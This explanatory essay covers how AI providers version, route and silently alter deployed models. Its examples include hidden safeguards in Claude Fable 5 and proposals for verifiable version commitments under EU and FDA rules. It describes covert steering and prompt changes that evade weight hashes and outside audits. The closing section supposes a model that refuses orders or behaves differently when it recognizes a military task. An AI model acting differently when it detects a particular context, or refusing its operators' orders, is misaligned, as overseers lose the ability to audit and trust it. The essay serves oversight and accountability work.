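OpenAI sells some models as dated snapshots, with names such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07. A customer who uses a snapshot relies on OpenAI not to change the model behind that name. The promise is useful, but the date doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular weights.

OpenAI promises to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation when it retires a model. It gave six months' notice before shutting down one image model in December 2026. Model names can still confuse customers. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the shutdown of the dated version of GPT-5 mini on 10 December would also affect the general name "gpt-5-mini".

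Other names refer to different models over time by design. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI updated it on 7 October and recommends its GPT-6 models for commercial software instead. Models in ChatGPT itself can also change while keeping the same name. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant without giving it a new version number. People who read the release notes knew about that update, but couldn't check whether the model had also changed on other days.

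Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, comes closer to a commitment. Its confidential service runs a language model in attested hardware under a policy that anyone can verify. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, this policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. If the policy lists several versions of the model, two users can still get different ones.

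### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that could change the model's behavior during a conversation. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic told the user.

The safeguards differed for requests about developing frontier language models. According to the system card, quoted at length by Willison (2026), these safeguards would not be visible, and Fable would not hand over to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make the answers less effective by modifying the prompt, adding small sets of extra weights, or using steering vectors, which push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction.

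Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to a passage Zvi reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* criticized the company for leaving this category out of the launch announcement, which described the visible safeguards.

After a public outcry, Anthropic changed its policy. Requests about frontier development now visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well, and API customers receive a reason. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers. Developers had already complained that year about unannounced changes that they said had made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, worse.

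A hash of Fable's weights would not have exposed the hidden safeguards, because changing the prompt or steering the activations doesn't alter the weights, and extra weights can be stored in a separate file. Outside tests would probably have missed the safeguards too. An auditor who sent 200 requests typical of Fable's traffic would have had a 94% chance of never triggering them.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that such changes are much easier to hide than changes to a model's training. A company could apply them to a political party or a single person, and remove them quickly. Governments could also press companies to use them, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech.

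Forethought, a research organization, wants companies to pledge not to use hidden, conditional changes of this kind and to publish a "system spec" that describes how the whole system behaves, including everything around the model. It considers this protection weak, but employees would at least know what counts as a violation and could report one. A commitment covering the whole system would let outsiders check more of it.

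### Lawful reasons for serving several versions

A strict rule of one model for everyone would prohibit Fable's visible safeguards as well as its hidden ones. It would also prohibit many ordinary practices. For example, OpenAI offers two tiers of models for finding security flaws, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, to approved defenders, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Under the rule, OpenAI would have to either give these models to attackers too or withhold them from defenders.

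Users also get different models during a roll-out. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it left out free users and warned that availability might vary as the roll-out continued. A gradual release limits the damage if a new version has a serious fault. Companies also run trials to compare versions, which requires giving different versions to different users.

| Reason for the difference | Example | What the provider could publish |
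|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to risky abilities | Daybreak's tiers for approved defenders | The conditions for approval and the number of approved accounts |
| Gradual roll-out or trial | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | The schedule and a random draw that assigns accounts |
| Routing between models | Fable 5 handing requests to Opus 4.8 | Hashes of both models and of the classifier |
| Urgent safety fix | A new filter after someone finds a way around the old one | The time of the change at once, and the details later |
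| System prompt and memory | A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences | A hash of the common instructions; each user sees their own data |

### Committing to a list, a rule and a record

Instead of one model, a provider could commit to a list of permitted versions, a rule that assigns requests to them, and a dated record of every change to either. For a request x from an account with properties a, the rule R picks the version

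v = R(a, x, s)

where s is a public random seed. The properties might include the customer's plan or approval as a security researcher. Each answer would then need evidence that R picked v and that v produced the answer. An attested router could provide this by running the committed rule and forwarding requests only to attested servers. If the rule has to stay secret, for example because attackers could learn to avoid a classifier, the provider could publish only its hash.

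For a gradual roll-out, the rule could turn H(s, account number) into a score from 0 to 99 and give the new version to accounts that score below a threshold. With a million accounts and a threshold of 5, about 50,000 would get it first. The provider could then raise the threshold to 25 and finally to 100, without taking the new version away from anyone. Users who know the seed can calculate their score and check that they got the right version.

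As in the visa lottery, the provider has to commit to the rule and the list of accounts before anyone draws the seed. Otherwise, it could give a new customer an account number that puts them in the group it wants. New accounts could use the old version until the next draw.

The provider could publish most changes in the record before they take effect, but an urgent fix can't wait for a notice period. The provider could be allowed to make emergency changes that expire after, say, three days unless it publishes an explanation. It could still abuse this exception, but everyone would see how often the provider used it.

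Under such a scheme, users would know that the same rule applied to everyone. This guarantee is closer to Kroll and colleagues' procedural regularity than to model uniformity. The rule could still be unfair. For example, it could send everyone who mentions a certain politician to a worse model. If only the rule's hash were public, an auditor would have to read the rule itself to find this out.

The account properties leave another gap if the provider decides who counts as a "high-risk" user, because it can put a journalist in that group and still follow the rule. Publishing the size of each group would expose a group of one, but the provider could hide the journalist among a thousand fake accounts. Users would need to see the properties recorded for their own account and have some way to challenge them.

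Memory and system prompts are difficult for a similar reason. Two people's saved preferences should differ, and a provider could hide an instruction among them. Showing users everything the model received with their question would expose such an instruction, but companies often want to keep their prompts secret.

### When the law treats a changed model as new

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, through a conformity assessment, before selling it. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means more than a change in the system's bytes. Article 3(23) defines it as a later change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider determined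 in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

The Act classifies most credit scoring as high-risk, although its rules for these systems take effect in stages. A lender that retrains its model every month gets a new hash each time, but may not need a new assessment if the original one covered the retraining. If the lender started using the model to screen tenants, the hash would stay the same, but the change of purpose could count as a substantial modification.

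The gap is wider for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further development of a model after the initial large training run as part of the same model's life cycle. The model behind a chatbot could therefore go through dozens of hashes and still legally be the same model. Its provider must keep the technical documentation up to date, but that duty gives ordinary users no right to see a list of versions.

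The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a closer equivalent to a committed rule for updates. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application each time. Under FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

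Under the guidance, a maker should also say whether an update will be the same on every device or adapted to a particular hospital or patient. This allows versions to differ for good reasons, as long as the maker explains the differences beforehand. But patients have to rely on the maker and the FDA to make sure updates follow the plan. A public record of hashes would let a hospital check that its device runs a version the plan allows, but the hospital would still need the test results to know whether that version works well.

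### A supplier's power to alter its model

In September 2026, a US appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, treating the power to change a model as a security risk in itself. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models.

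A month earlier, a federal court in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different law because it was retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In that case, the government conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor access to the deployed systems.

A commitment could address the fear that a supplier will secretly alter a model after delivery. The Pentagon could record the hash of the version it tested and use hardware that loads only that version. It could require both the supplier and its own staff to sign each update, so that neither could replace the model alone. The commitment would also have to cover the system prompt and the filters.

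The hash would not reveal anything the supplier had trained into the model before delivery. If the model refused certain orders, or behaved differently when it recognized a military task, it would keep doing so and its hash would still match. A commitment also could not make Anthropic provide the next version or agree to uses it objects to. If the Pentagon refused all updates to avoid the risk of tampering, it would also have to keep any flaws in the old version.
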